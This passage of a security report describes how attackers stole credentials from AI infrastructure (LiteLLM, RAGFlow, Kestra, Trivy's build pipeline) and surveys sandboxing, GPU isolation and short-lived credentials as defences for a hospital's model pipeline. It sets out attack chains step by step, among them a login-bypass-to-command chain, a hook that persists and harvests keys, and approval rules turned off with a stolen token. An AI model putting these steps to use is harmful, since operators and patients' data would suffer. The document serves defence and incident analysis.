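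Sites that host other people's applications, such as Hugging Face's Spaces, also store many secrets. In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that an intruder had read some of these secrets. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them, but the owners had to replace their keys for other services themselves.

### A LiteLLM gateway

In August 2026, Microsoft described attacks on three AI systems: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow document system and a Kestra orchestration tool. Microsoft sells the security software it used to investigate the attacks. Microsoft didn't name the victims or estimate how common such attacks are, so the cases are more useful for showing how the thefts worked than for judging the risk.

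LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to more than 100 language models. The attack on it went as follows:

1. The attacker got the gateway to run commands. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker likely got in through the gateway's exposed interface.
2. The commands read the gateway's environment variables and picked out anything that looked like a secret. These included provider keys, the gateway's master key, passwords for its web interface and the connection string for its database. The program that sent them to the attacker could use three different tools, in case one was missing or blocked.
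3. The attacker used the connection string to log in to the gateway's PostgreSQL database, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They copied the tables that held the model settings and virtual keys. The model settings could include more provider keys.

The evidence is consistent with attackers combining two known flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands through a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools. CVE-2026-48710, in the web framework Starlette, can let a request bypass the login check in some configurations. An attacker who combines them can run commands on a vulnerable gateway exposed to the internet without logging in.

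Between the second and third steps, the attacker installed a miner, a program that uses the victim's processors to earn cryptocurrency, and removed scheduled tasks belonging to rival miners. They also added their own login key to one of the machine's accounts. An owner who only installed the LiteLLM fix would have left the attacker with that way in and all the stolen keys.

### Keys typed into RAGFlow

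RAGFlow lets a language model answer questions from a collection of documents. Users enter a provider's key on its settings page, and the attacker altered the program to copy each key as they entered it.

The first sign of the attack was a request from RAGFlow's server to an address the attacker had supplied. The address belonged to a testing service that records who contacts it, so the attacker could learn that the server would fetch links for them. This looks like a search for a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw. Several days later, the attacker ran code in RAGFlow.

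That code found the RAGFlow installation and added a hidden file containing a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the program reaches a certain point. The attacker also changed RAGFlow's startup files to load the hook every time the program started. When a user added or changed a model provider, the hook sent the attacker the provider's name, the model, the address and the key. It suppressed its own errors, so the settings page kept working even if the theft failed.

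Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker likely came in through RAGFlow's exposed interface, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them run code. It lists four published flaws that could have done so. Two involve templates written in Jinja2, the template language involved in the SGLang flaw. The third lets an attacker overwrite files, and the fourth lets them bypass a sandbox. Microsoft couldn't distinguish between the four from the evidence because the relevant code all runs in the same process.

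This method makes replacing stolen keys harder. If the owner suspected a theft and entered a new key in the same RAGFlow installation, the attacker would get that one too unless the owner had first removed the hook. Rebuilding the container from a clean image would have removed it, provided the altered files weren't on a storage volume that outlived the container.

### Kestra and the Docker socket

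Kestra's users define workflows, which can include commands for Kestra to run. An attacker who can create a workflow can therefore run code without exploiting another flaw. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker likely got in through CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets attackers bypass Kestra's login.

The attacker's workflow opened a command line on the Kestra worker, which carries out tasks. The worker had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, the software that runs the containers. Operators sometimes make the socket available inside a container so that a workflow can start other containers. Anyone with access to it can also read the settings of every container Docker manages, including environment variables. The attacker read these settings, which exposed any cloud keys, database passwords and tokens the other containers had received at startup.

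The socket can also let an attacker escape from the container to the host, but reading the settings didn't require that. Programs with no flaw of their own had their secrets exposed because they ran alongside Kestra.

The attacker then installed a miner. Later, they ran a script that collected more data and saved the results in Kestra's key-value store, where workflows normally keep small pieces of information. The attacker could presumably read the results through the interface they had broken into, without the worker having to send them anywhere.

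Microsoft saw no miner in the RAGFlow attack, where the attacker seems to have wanted only model keys. This doesn't fit Microsoft's conclusion that the attackers' objectives were consistent across the three systems and included making money from the victims' computing power.

### The compromised scanner in LiteLLM's build system

Earlier, in March 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package. The first victims were LiteLLM's own developers. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* points out that the attackers added the harmful code to the releases rather than exploiting a vulnerability in LiteLLM.

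The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many build systems run automatically. In late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build system and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

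The attackers also changed older versions of Trivy's GitHub tool. GitHub users often refer to a build tool by a tag, a label such as a version number, which the tool's maintainers can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the tool's 77 tags to malicious code and copied the original author names, dates and descriptions, so the history looked normal at a glance. The malicious code collected secrets from the build machine and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

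LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain how the theft reached them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes:

- All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
- The credentials for publishing releases were static secrets stored in environment variables.
- The build system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran the compromised one.

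One of those credentials was a token for PyPI, the public site from which Python's installer downloads packages. The token still worked on 24 March, four days after Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users. The attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. They didn't change LiteLLM's main source code, so a user who read the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

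According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched for environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and the keys used to log in to other machines. They sent what they found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. Coopersmith (2026) warned the same day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, that a machine with this version could have its secrets stolen even if no program on it used LiteLLM.

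Many people install LiteLLM without choosing to, because other packages depend on it. SOCRadar (2026), a security vendor, gives MLflow and CrewAI as examples. Operators who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe, because that image pinned its dependencies and didn't use the compromised packages.

### How long the packages were available

Accounts of the attack disagree about when PyPI quarantined the packages, which stopped people from downloading them:

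| Source | Time from upload to quarantine | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| NHS England, as reported by The CyberSec Guru | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |

FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. In a later analysis, it puts the quarantine at 11:25 UTC. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be about 11:58 UTC, after the quarantine time FutureSearch gives.

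PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is more likely to be right than 40 minutes, because PyPI runs the site and its download count fits the longer period better. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At that rate, all versions together would have at most 80,000 installations in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions alone. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute, or roughly 40% to 50% of normal traffic. PyPI takes this to be the share of installations that fetch the latest version automatically.

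Someone who checks only the 40 minutes that LiteLLM reported could miss a malicious version installed an hour later. LiteLLM itself advises checking the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. A company's own package cache could have kept supplying them after that.

### The damage and the arrests

The download figures include repeated automated downloads, so they don't show how many organisations lost secrets. Victim estimates also cover different parts of the campaign.

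Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, reports that the security company CloudSEK found the LiteLLM attack took cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar describes what seems to be the same analysis, but says it covers five days of credential theft that started with the Trivy scanner. If so, the 2,500 probably include organisations that ran Trivy but never installed LiteLLM.

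The Australian Federal Police gave a lower figure for the hackers' activities as a whole. According to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), they estimated that the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. They also said the hackers had stolen over half a million credentials and at least 300 GB of data, and put the victims' repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The police expected to identify more victims from seized equipment. Neither estimate shows how many of the stolen credentials were used.

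Some stolen credentials led to further attacks. A malicious version of another PyPI package, telnyx, appeared on 27 March. Akamai (2026), which sells security services, also reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with the attackers. Such a group can use stolen credentials to enter a company's network, then lock its files and demand payment. In May, the attackers claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories. Krebs reports that a GitHub developer had installed an extension containing the attackers' malware.

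Investigators attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. On 27 August 2026, Australian police said they had charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, who they allege are members. The FBI took part in the investigation and said it was still investigating others in several countries.

The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP is a community of skilled individuals rather than "a structured criminal crew with a single operator". The source code of its self-spreading malware, Shai-Hulud, has been public since May. The group then offered $1,000 to whoever could use it to compromise the most popular packages, partly to recruit people.

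It is unclear how much the attackers cared about AI. Trend Micro thinks the March campaign didn't specifically target AI systems and reached LiteLLM through a developer tool, but the attack on RAGFlow was aimed at model keys. In either case, a gateway's keys can be worth stealing because a thief can easily use them to run expensive models for free.

### Which controls would have stopped the thefts

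In each case, the attacker ran code somewhere that gave access to valuable credentials. The controls that would have helped differ because the attackers got in by different routes:

| Case | Control that would have stopped the attack | Control that would have limited the theft |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | Keep the gateway's management functions off the internet | Allow outgoing connections only to the services the gateway needs |
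| RAGFlow | Let only known users' machines reach the application | Make the program's files read-only, so that the hook can't survive a restart |
| Kestra | Keep the workflow interface off the internet, or fix the login flaw | Don't give the worker access to the Docker socket |
| LiteLLM's build system | Run the scanner in an environment without the publishing token | Use publishing tokens that expire within minutes |
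| Users who installed LiteLLM | Fix the version in advance, or wait a few days before installing new releases | Keep fewer secrets on machines that install packages |

If the attackers used the flaws Microsoft suspects, a password would not have been enough to protect Kestra or the LiteLLM gateway, because the flaws let attackers bypass the login on both. Restricting who could connect would have kept out attackers on the internet, but not one already inside the network.

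Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. This would have stopped the simplest theft in the LiteLLM case. But the gateway needs the keys, so an attacker who can run code as the gateway can often fetch them from the store too. Microsoft also recommends blocking public access to the database. That protects well against a thief who uses the connection string from elsewhere, but in this case the request came from the gateway, whose requests the database had to accept.

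Limits on outgoing connections would have made the LiteLLM and RAGFlow thefts much harder, because both attackers had to send the secrets out. The limits would have been less effective at protecting the data that the Kestra attacker saved inside Kestra, but they could have blocked the miner and the download of the attacker's script.

The simplest remedy for LiteLLM's build system would have been to keep the publishing token away from the scanner, which had no need for it. Dholakia and Jaff describe plans to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments and to stop using long-lived publishing tokens. Pinning Trivy would also have helped, but only if the pinned reference couldn't be changed. A project that pinned Trivy's GitHub tool to one of the 76 altered tags would still have run the malicious code. Aqua Security advises pinning to the full commit hash, which identifies one exact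 version of the code.

PyPI recommends that users keep a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of each package, and wait before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for less than three hours by even the longest estimate. A delay works only if someone else notices the problem during that time, and it can hold up urgent security fixes, so some update tools let those fixes skip it.

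The hospital's build system could have the same weakness as LiteLLM's. If it scans container images in the environment that holds its hub token, an attacker who compromises the scanner could steal the token and use it to replace the hospital's model. The hospital can avoid this by giving the token only to the step that uploads the model and running that step on a separate machine after the scan.

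## Sandboxing the programs that read untrusted data

A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits what a program can access, even after an attacker takes control of it. Similarly, keeping the publishing token away from LiteLLM's scanner would have limited the theft, though it wouldn't have protected the scanner itself. Input validation is meant to stop the attacker from gaining control. The hospital needs both because it can't expect to find every decoder fault in advance.

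How well an ordinary container confines a hostile program depends on the container's settings and the kernel it runs on. To judge any sandbox, an operator has to ask which files, network addresses and kernel functions a hostile program inside it could reach.

### System-call filters and containers

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Each such request is a system call. The simplest sandbox is a separate process with a filter that permits only certain system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A decoder that receives an open file and returns pixels needs nearly as few calls as the trivial program, so its filter can be strict.

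System call filters add little running time, but developers have to work out which calls a program needs, and blocking any of those breaks it. The process also still uses the host's kernel, so a bug in a permitted call can let an attacker escape the sandbox.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks and limits its memory and processor time, but it normally shares the host's kernel. According to E2B, which sells an alternative to containers, a 2026 kernel flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary process change four bytes in the page cache, the kernel's copy of files in memory. Containers share that cache, so a change in one container reached all the others. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes a September kernel flaw that let code in a container become root, the account with full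 control of the host. Attack code was public before Ubuntu 26.04 had a fix.

### gVisor and Firecracker

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go. It answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of its own calls to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry can't normally open host files or create network sockets. An attacker would usually have to exploit the Sentry first and then find a bug in one of the few host calls it can make.

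*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead for a healthcare company's AI agents. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20 to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. The delay hardly mattered because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. But the agents called a model on Amazon's cloud, so the figures don't measure gVisor's overhead when the model runs on a local GPU.

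A virtual machine goes further by giving the program its own complete kernel, which the processor's hardware isolates from the host. Amazon's Firecracker runs very small virtual machines called microVMs. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million in the older program QEMU, mostly because Firecracker's developers left out features. Agache and colleagues, who built it, measured a memory overhead of about 3 MB per microVM and a start-up time under 125 milliseconds. Disk access was much slower than the hardware allowed. A microVM managed about 13,000 small reads a second, while the hardware was capable of over 340,000. These figures are from 2020, and the developers expected to improve the disk speed.

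Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running untrusted code. They ran the same data-processing script in each and counted the different system calls that reached the host:

| Product | Type | Different host calls | Kernel that the program sees | Filter on host calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | Its own | On 32 of 33 threads |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | Its own | Yes, 55 calls allowed |
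| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | Its own | None |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | The Sentry | Yes, 84 calls allowed |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | The host's | None |

The count measures how much of the host's kernel each product used, not how easily an attacker could escape. Microsandbox made fewer kinds of system call than gVisor, but no filter would stop an attacker who took over its virtual machine software from making others. gVisor's developers argue that virtualization hardware doesn't in itself make a system safer, since the supporting software can have bugs too.

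Updating a sandbox may matter as much as choosing its type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B hadn't changed its default Firecracker release for 399 days. They assumed one organisation running untrusted code on its own machines, and didn't test whether customers sharing a machine could attack each other.

A researcher tested that boundary in a $1 million challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company that uses Firecracker. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code inside a microVM could read the host's memory through a flaw in the host's networking code. The microVM itself was not at fault, but it depended on the host to carry its network traffic. Each packet leaked about 32 bytes, so leaking a megabyte would take some 31,000 packets. The leak worked on Vercel's live service, but the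 researcher took full control of a host only on his own test machines. Vercel said no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and nobody had reported a real attack.

### WebAssembly for small parsers

A small decoder may not need a separate process. If it's written in C, a developer can compile it to WebAssembly, an instruction format that browser developers designed for running untrusted code, and run it inside the application. The decoder gets its own block of memory and can't read or write outside it. It also can't make system calls, and the only outside functions it can call are those the application supplies.

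A bug like OpenCV's palette overflow could then corrupt the decoder's own data and produce a false image, but the attacker couldn't read a password elsewhere in the application. The decoder usually runs more slowly this way than as native code, and some libraries are hard to recompile. Agache and colleagues considered similar methods, such as isolating programs inside a Java virtual machine, and found them unsuitable for Amazon's services because customers upload arbitrary Linux programs. They also note that programs sharing a process can be more exposed to attacks such as Spectre, in which an attacker infers secrets from side effects of the processor's operation. Neither objection matters much for a single image library that the hospital compiles itself, provided the code can't send out any secrets it obtains.

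### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

A program that uses a GPU has to send commands to the GPU's driver, which normally runs in the host's kernel. Giving a container GPU access therefore adds a way for an attacker to send input to this driver. The driver is large and the commands are complicated. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver on 30 September 2026 and rated 63 of them high severity. The total includes flaws in the Windows version, so a Linux server would have had fewer.

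GPU memory can also be vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that bits change in the cells next to them. Error-correcting memory is supposed to repair such changes. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that got past this protection on a workstation GPU and gained root on the host.

Inference servers also run several users' prompts together in one process on one GPU. A sandbox isolates that process from the rest of the machine but doesn't isolate the users' data from each other. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes tracking each user's data as it moves through the GPU's calculations. In tests on an NVIDIA A800, the tracking reduced the number of requests the server could handle by up to 5%.

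### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape

Operators usually give containers access to a GPU with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In 2025, researchers at Wiz, which sells cloud security software, found that a malicious container image could use the toolkit to take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which has a CVSS score of 9.0:

1. A container image can set environment variables, which are meant for the programs inside the container.
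2. When a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a small program called a hook to connect it to the driver. The hook runs on the host with high privileges, because the container can't make this connection itself.
3. The hook also received the image's environment variables. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library when it starts.
4. The hook was working in the container's own folder, so the variable could point to a library in the attacker's image. The library's code then ran as root on the host.

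The escape happened while the container was still starting, so a stricter filter on the program inside wouldn't have helped. Closing ports wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker only needed someone to run the image. NVIDIA published its advisory on 15 July 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a CISA assessment dated 18 July that lists no exploitation.

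The danger was greatest for cloud services that run customers' images side by side. Wiz had already used similar flaws to reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, and it advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers. The hospital runs only images it has chosen, but many of these build on somebody else's base image, and an attacker could have set the variable in that base image.

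Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another serious flaw in the toolkit, a race condition in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. An attacker could use the flaw to run code and gain higher privileges. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) dates it to 1 July 2026 and gives it a score of 8.5. Version 1.19.1 fixed it.

In December 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud disclosed an attack through GPU software. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that attackers used flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to break into containers and a hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and that they installed malware. The company hadn't said which flaws they used or confirmed that they took data, but it had found signs that some customers' machines on the affected hypervisor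 had communicated with outside addresses.

### GPU access from gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor can't answer GPU commands itself, because it would have to reproduce NVIDIA's driver. It checks each command against an allowlist and passes permitted ones to the real driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* acknowledges that a driver flaw in a permitted command remains exploitable. gVisor still blocks commands that it doesn't support, and still protects the rest of the host's kernel. Its developers describe the overhead as negligible but give no figures. The allowlist also has to match the driver version, so an operator who needs an urgent driver update may have to wait for gVisor to support it.

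Firecracker's developers removed GPU support to keep the program small. Other virtual machine software can use passthrough, which gives one virtual machine direct access to a whole GPU. The driver then runs in that machine's kernel, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of the virtual machine but still has to escape to the host. *MaLV-OS* (2025) reports an average performance overhead of 13% for a set of standard model-training tasks, and a higher overhead for tasks that prepare a lot of data on the main processor before sending it to the GPU. Training and answering requests use a machine differently, so the hospital's overhead could be higher or lower.

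Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) took privileges away from the driver itself using CHERI, a processor design that limits which memory each piece of code can use. General calculations on the GPU then took 6% longer on average and 36.6% longer in the worst case. The method needs special processors, so the hospital couldn't use it on ordinary servers.

Starting a fresh GPU container for every letter would be slow. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) found that attaching the GPU added more than 1.5 seconds, and loading the GPU libraries took another 1.5 seconds. A real inference server would also have to reload the model. Keeping the GPU process running and doing the risky parsing elsewhere is more practical.

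### Confidential computing

A sandbox protects the host from the program inside it, and confidential computing does the reverse. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. It can also sign a statement of which software the virtual machine started with, a process called attestation. The owner can withhold a decryption key until the statement matches the expected software. Some data-centre GPUs also support confidential computing and encrypt the data that travels between the processor and the GPU.

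If the hospital rented machines from a cloud company, this would make it harder for someone who had taken over the hypervisor to read letters in memory. It adds less when the hospital owns the machines and trusts their administrators. It does not protect against a malicious image that takes over the decoder, because the attacker's code would run inside the protected machine and could read the same unencrypted data as the decoder.

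### Three sandboxes for the hospital

The hospital could divide its risky work like this:

| Task | Sandbox | Input | Network access | Secrets | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a Pickle model | A microVM that the hospital deletes afterwards | The downloaded model, read-only | None | None | A safetensors file |
| Decoding attachments | A new microVM for each letter, or a WebAssembly decoder | One attachment | None | None | Raw pixels and page sizes |
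| Running the model | gVisor or a virtual machine with a GPU | The safetensors file and freshly made PNG pages | Replies to the gateway only | Its own API key | A summary |

The program that downloads models holds the hub token, so it stays outside the conversion sandbox and only puts the files where the sandbox can read them. The converted file is still untrusted, because a malicious model could take over the conversion and write altered weights or a malformed header into the output. The inference server therefore needs a safetensors reader that checks the header, and the hospital still has to test the model's answers.

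Decoding each letter in its own microVM would add little delay. If the hospital received 2,000 letters a day and each microVM took 125 milliseconds to start, start-up would take about four minutes of machine time a day. A page of 11.6 million bytes would take about 7 milliseconds to leave the microVM at the 14 gigabits a second that Agache and colleagues measured. Both the start-up and the transfer are short compared with the time a model needs to write a summary.

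With this arrangement, the process that uses the GPU never reads a file that a stranger made. An attacker who took over the attachment decoder would not find any passwords, other patients' letters or a GPU driver there. They could still return a false page, so the hospital should keep the original for staff to compare with it. Prompt injection also remains possible.

### Secrets, open networks and control sockets

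A sandbox doesn't protect what the operator puts inside it. If the letter application started the decoder with a copy of its own environment variables, an attacker who took over the decoder would have the database password without escaping the sandbox. The inference server has to hold patients' letters to process them, so a sandbox can't keep the letters from an attacker who takes over the server, but it can make them harder to send out.

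How well a sandbox protects other systems and data depends on the rules for outgoing connections. Vercel warns that code in a microVM can do harm without escaping if the operator has overlooked a single network path. The code could use that path to send out data or attack an internal service that trusts the machine. gVisor also leaves these rules to the operator, and its developers warn that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

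Vercel enforces its rules on the host, outside the microVM, where the code inside can't change them. According to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*, its firewall intercepts DNS, the system that looks up website names, as well as ordinary connections. This matters because an attacker can hide stolen data in the names a program looks up. An allowlist of destinations can also let data out if it includes a site that accepts uploads. For example, a program allowed to contact a model hub could send letters there using the attacker's account. The decoder and the model converter don't need a network, so they can run without one, which avoids these leaks.

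The software that enforces the sandbox's rules can also have flaws. OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports several flaws that NVIDIA fixed in August. One, with a score of 9.9, let code escape from the sandbox, and another let code bypass the network rules. On a promotional page, NVIDIA says that all of an OpenShell sandbox's other restrictions stay in force when it is given a GPU. Even if they do, code in the sandbox can then send commands to the GPU driver, and restrictions on files and networks don't fix flaws in the driver.

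Access to a control socket can let a program bypass its sandbox entirely. In the Kestra case, for example, an attacker with access to the Docker socket could read other containers' secrets without needing a sandbox escape. Operators can expose such a socket deliberately, or a bug can expose it. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes flaws in Docker's own sandbox product that could expose host files or sockets outside the folder the user chose to share. Docker fixed them in version 0.42.0, and nobody had reported an attack.

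### Who uses these sandboxes

Amazon has used Firecracker since 2018 for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. By 2020, Lambda handled trillions of requests a month, with hundreds or thousands of microVMs on each machine. Before Firecracker, Amazon already put different customers in different virtual machines and used containers only to separate programs belonging to the same customer. Vercel and E2B now use Firecracker for code that AI agents write. Google's cloud offers gVisor with GPUs, and gVisor's developers base their choice of supported drivers on that service.

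These companies isolate whole programs that customers or agents supply. The hospital's plan applies the same tools to smaller jobs, such as reading one attachment. Chromium's separate decoding processes are the closer precedent for those jobs. Model hubs need both kinds of isolation because they run customers' applications and open the files customers upload. If Hugging Face had processed the malicious dataset of July 2026 in a sandbox with no credentials and no route to other internal systems, the intruder would have had much less to use.

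## Least privilege and short-lived credentials

A sandboxed decoder can run without credentials, but the letter application, the gateway and the build system can't. An attacker who takes over one of them can do whatever its credentials allow. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among eight design principles and applies it to programs as well as people. It defines a principal as the entity that receives permissions, and treats it as the unit of accountability. Five programs that share one key are a single principal, so a log of the key's use doesn't show which program did what.

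### Four limits on a credential

An operator can limit which resources a credential opens, which actions it permits, how long it works and where it works from. For the hub token that downloads the hospital's model, the difference could look like this:

| Limit | A broad token | What the download needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Every repository the hospital's account can open | One model |
| Actions | Read, change and delete | Read |
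| Time | Until someone cancels it | The few minutes of the download |
| Place | Any address on the internet | The machine that downloads models |

Few services offer all four limits, and the first two are the most common. A password typed into a settings file usually has no time limit, because somebody would have to type in a new one each time it expired. Removing the time limit is convenient because nobody has to think about the password again, but that also makes it dangerous.

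### How workload identity replaces a stored key

Workload identity is an identity that the platform running a program vouches for, and that the program exchanges for short-lived credentials. Suppose the hospital runs its letter application on Kubernetes and keeps scanned letters in a storage system on its own network. The exchange would work like this:

1. An administrator writes a rule in the storage system. It says which Kubernetes installation to trust, and that the letter application there may read and write in the folder for incoming scans. The rule contains no secret.
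2. When the application starts, Kubernetes gives it a signed token. The token names the platform, the application and the service it is meant for, and has an expiry time. The private key that made the signature stays with Kubernetes.
3. The application sends the token to the storage system.
4. The storage system checks the signature with the platform's public key. It also checks the expiry time and the intended service, then looks for a rule about this application.
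5. It returns a temporary credential with the permissions in the rule.
6. The application uses this credential and requests another before it expires.

Amazon Web Services offers short-lived credentials that last an hour by default and can last as little as 15 minutes.

The signed token is a secret until it expires, since anyone who copies it can try to exchange it. Naming the intended service in the token prevents a service that receives it from using it at another. The scheme also depends on the platform distinguishing between programs. If the administrator runs the letter application and a test program under the same Kubernetes account, both have access to the patients' scans.

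### A permanent administrator key and a 15-minute credential

Suppose the storage system holds the hospital's model files and two years of scanned letters. At 2,000 letters a day and 1 MB each, the archive has 1.46 million letters, or 1.46 TB. New scans go into the incoming folder, and a separate program moves them to the archive every night, so the folder never holds more than 2,000. A thief who can download 1 gigabit a second copies the letter application's credential from a log, and the hospital finds out 90 days later. These numbers are all invented.

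| Credential | How long it works | Letters the thief can copy | What else the thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent administrator key | 90 days | All 1.46 million, plus 180,000 new ones | Delete the archive, replace the model, create more keys |
| 15-minute administrator credential | Up to 15 minutes | About 112,000 | The same |
| Permanent key for the incoming folder | 90 days | 180,000 | Alter incoming scans |
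| 15-minute credential for the incoming folder | Up to 15 minutes | At most 2,000 | Alter incoming scans |

The second row understates the risk because an administrator's credential can create a new permanent key. A thief who does this within the 15 minutes gains the same access as in the first row. A short lifetime is therefore of little use until the hospital also limits the credential's permissions. Once it does, the short lifetime reduces the loss from 180,000 letters to 2,000.

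The last row is also a worst case, since a thief who finds the credential in yesterday's log gets nothing. Limiting where the credential can be used would help in all four rows. If the storage system accepted it only from the letter application's machine, a thief elsewhere couldn't use it.

### Publishing a package without a stored token

PyPI has a version of this exchange called Trusted Publishing. A package's maintainer tells PyPI which GitHub repository and workflow (a script of build steps that GitHub runs) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub signs a token that names the repository and workflow. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks the signature and compares the names with the maintainer's entry. If both match, PyPI returns an upload token that works only for that package and expires after 15 minutes. The build system therefore has no permanent PyPI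 token for a compromised scanner to steal.

LiteLLM adopted this method after attackers stole its publishing token in March 2026. PyPI (2026) reports that telnyx, the other package in that attack, did too. LiteLLM stopped releasing software for a week while it rebuilt its build system, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the project also began running security scans and tests in isolated environments, handling releases in a separate repository, signing its container images, and preventing anyone from moving a Docker release tag to different content.

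*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends Trusted Publishing because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". This holds for the March attack, in which the thieves used a stored token, but not for the October attack, in which an attacker made LiteLLM's own release process publish malware.

### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

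1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke. They never revoked it.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and copied a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation and had the owner's full access.
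3. The attacker added workflows that collected the secrets available to LiteLLM's build jobs. These included tokens belonging to two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository. They couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval rule.
5. On 21 October, they started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

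A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

Trusted Publishing establishes which workflow is uploading a package, but not whether the people controlling the workflow are honest. The signature on the release didn't help for the same reason. A GitHub token that allowed only proposals to named repositories would have helped more, because the attacker couldn't have used it to turn off the approval rule.

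A time limit on the master key would probably have helped as well. The attacker first used the key 136 days after LiteLLM published it, so a 90-day key would have expired by then. But anyone who found it in the summer could still have used it.

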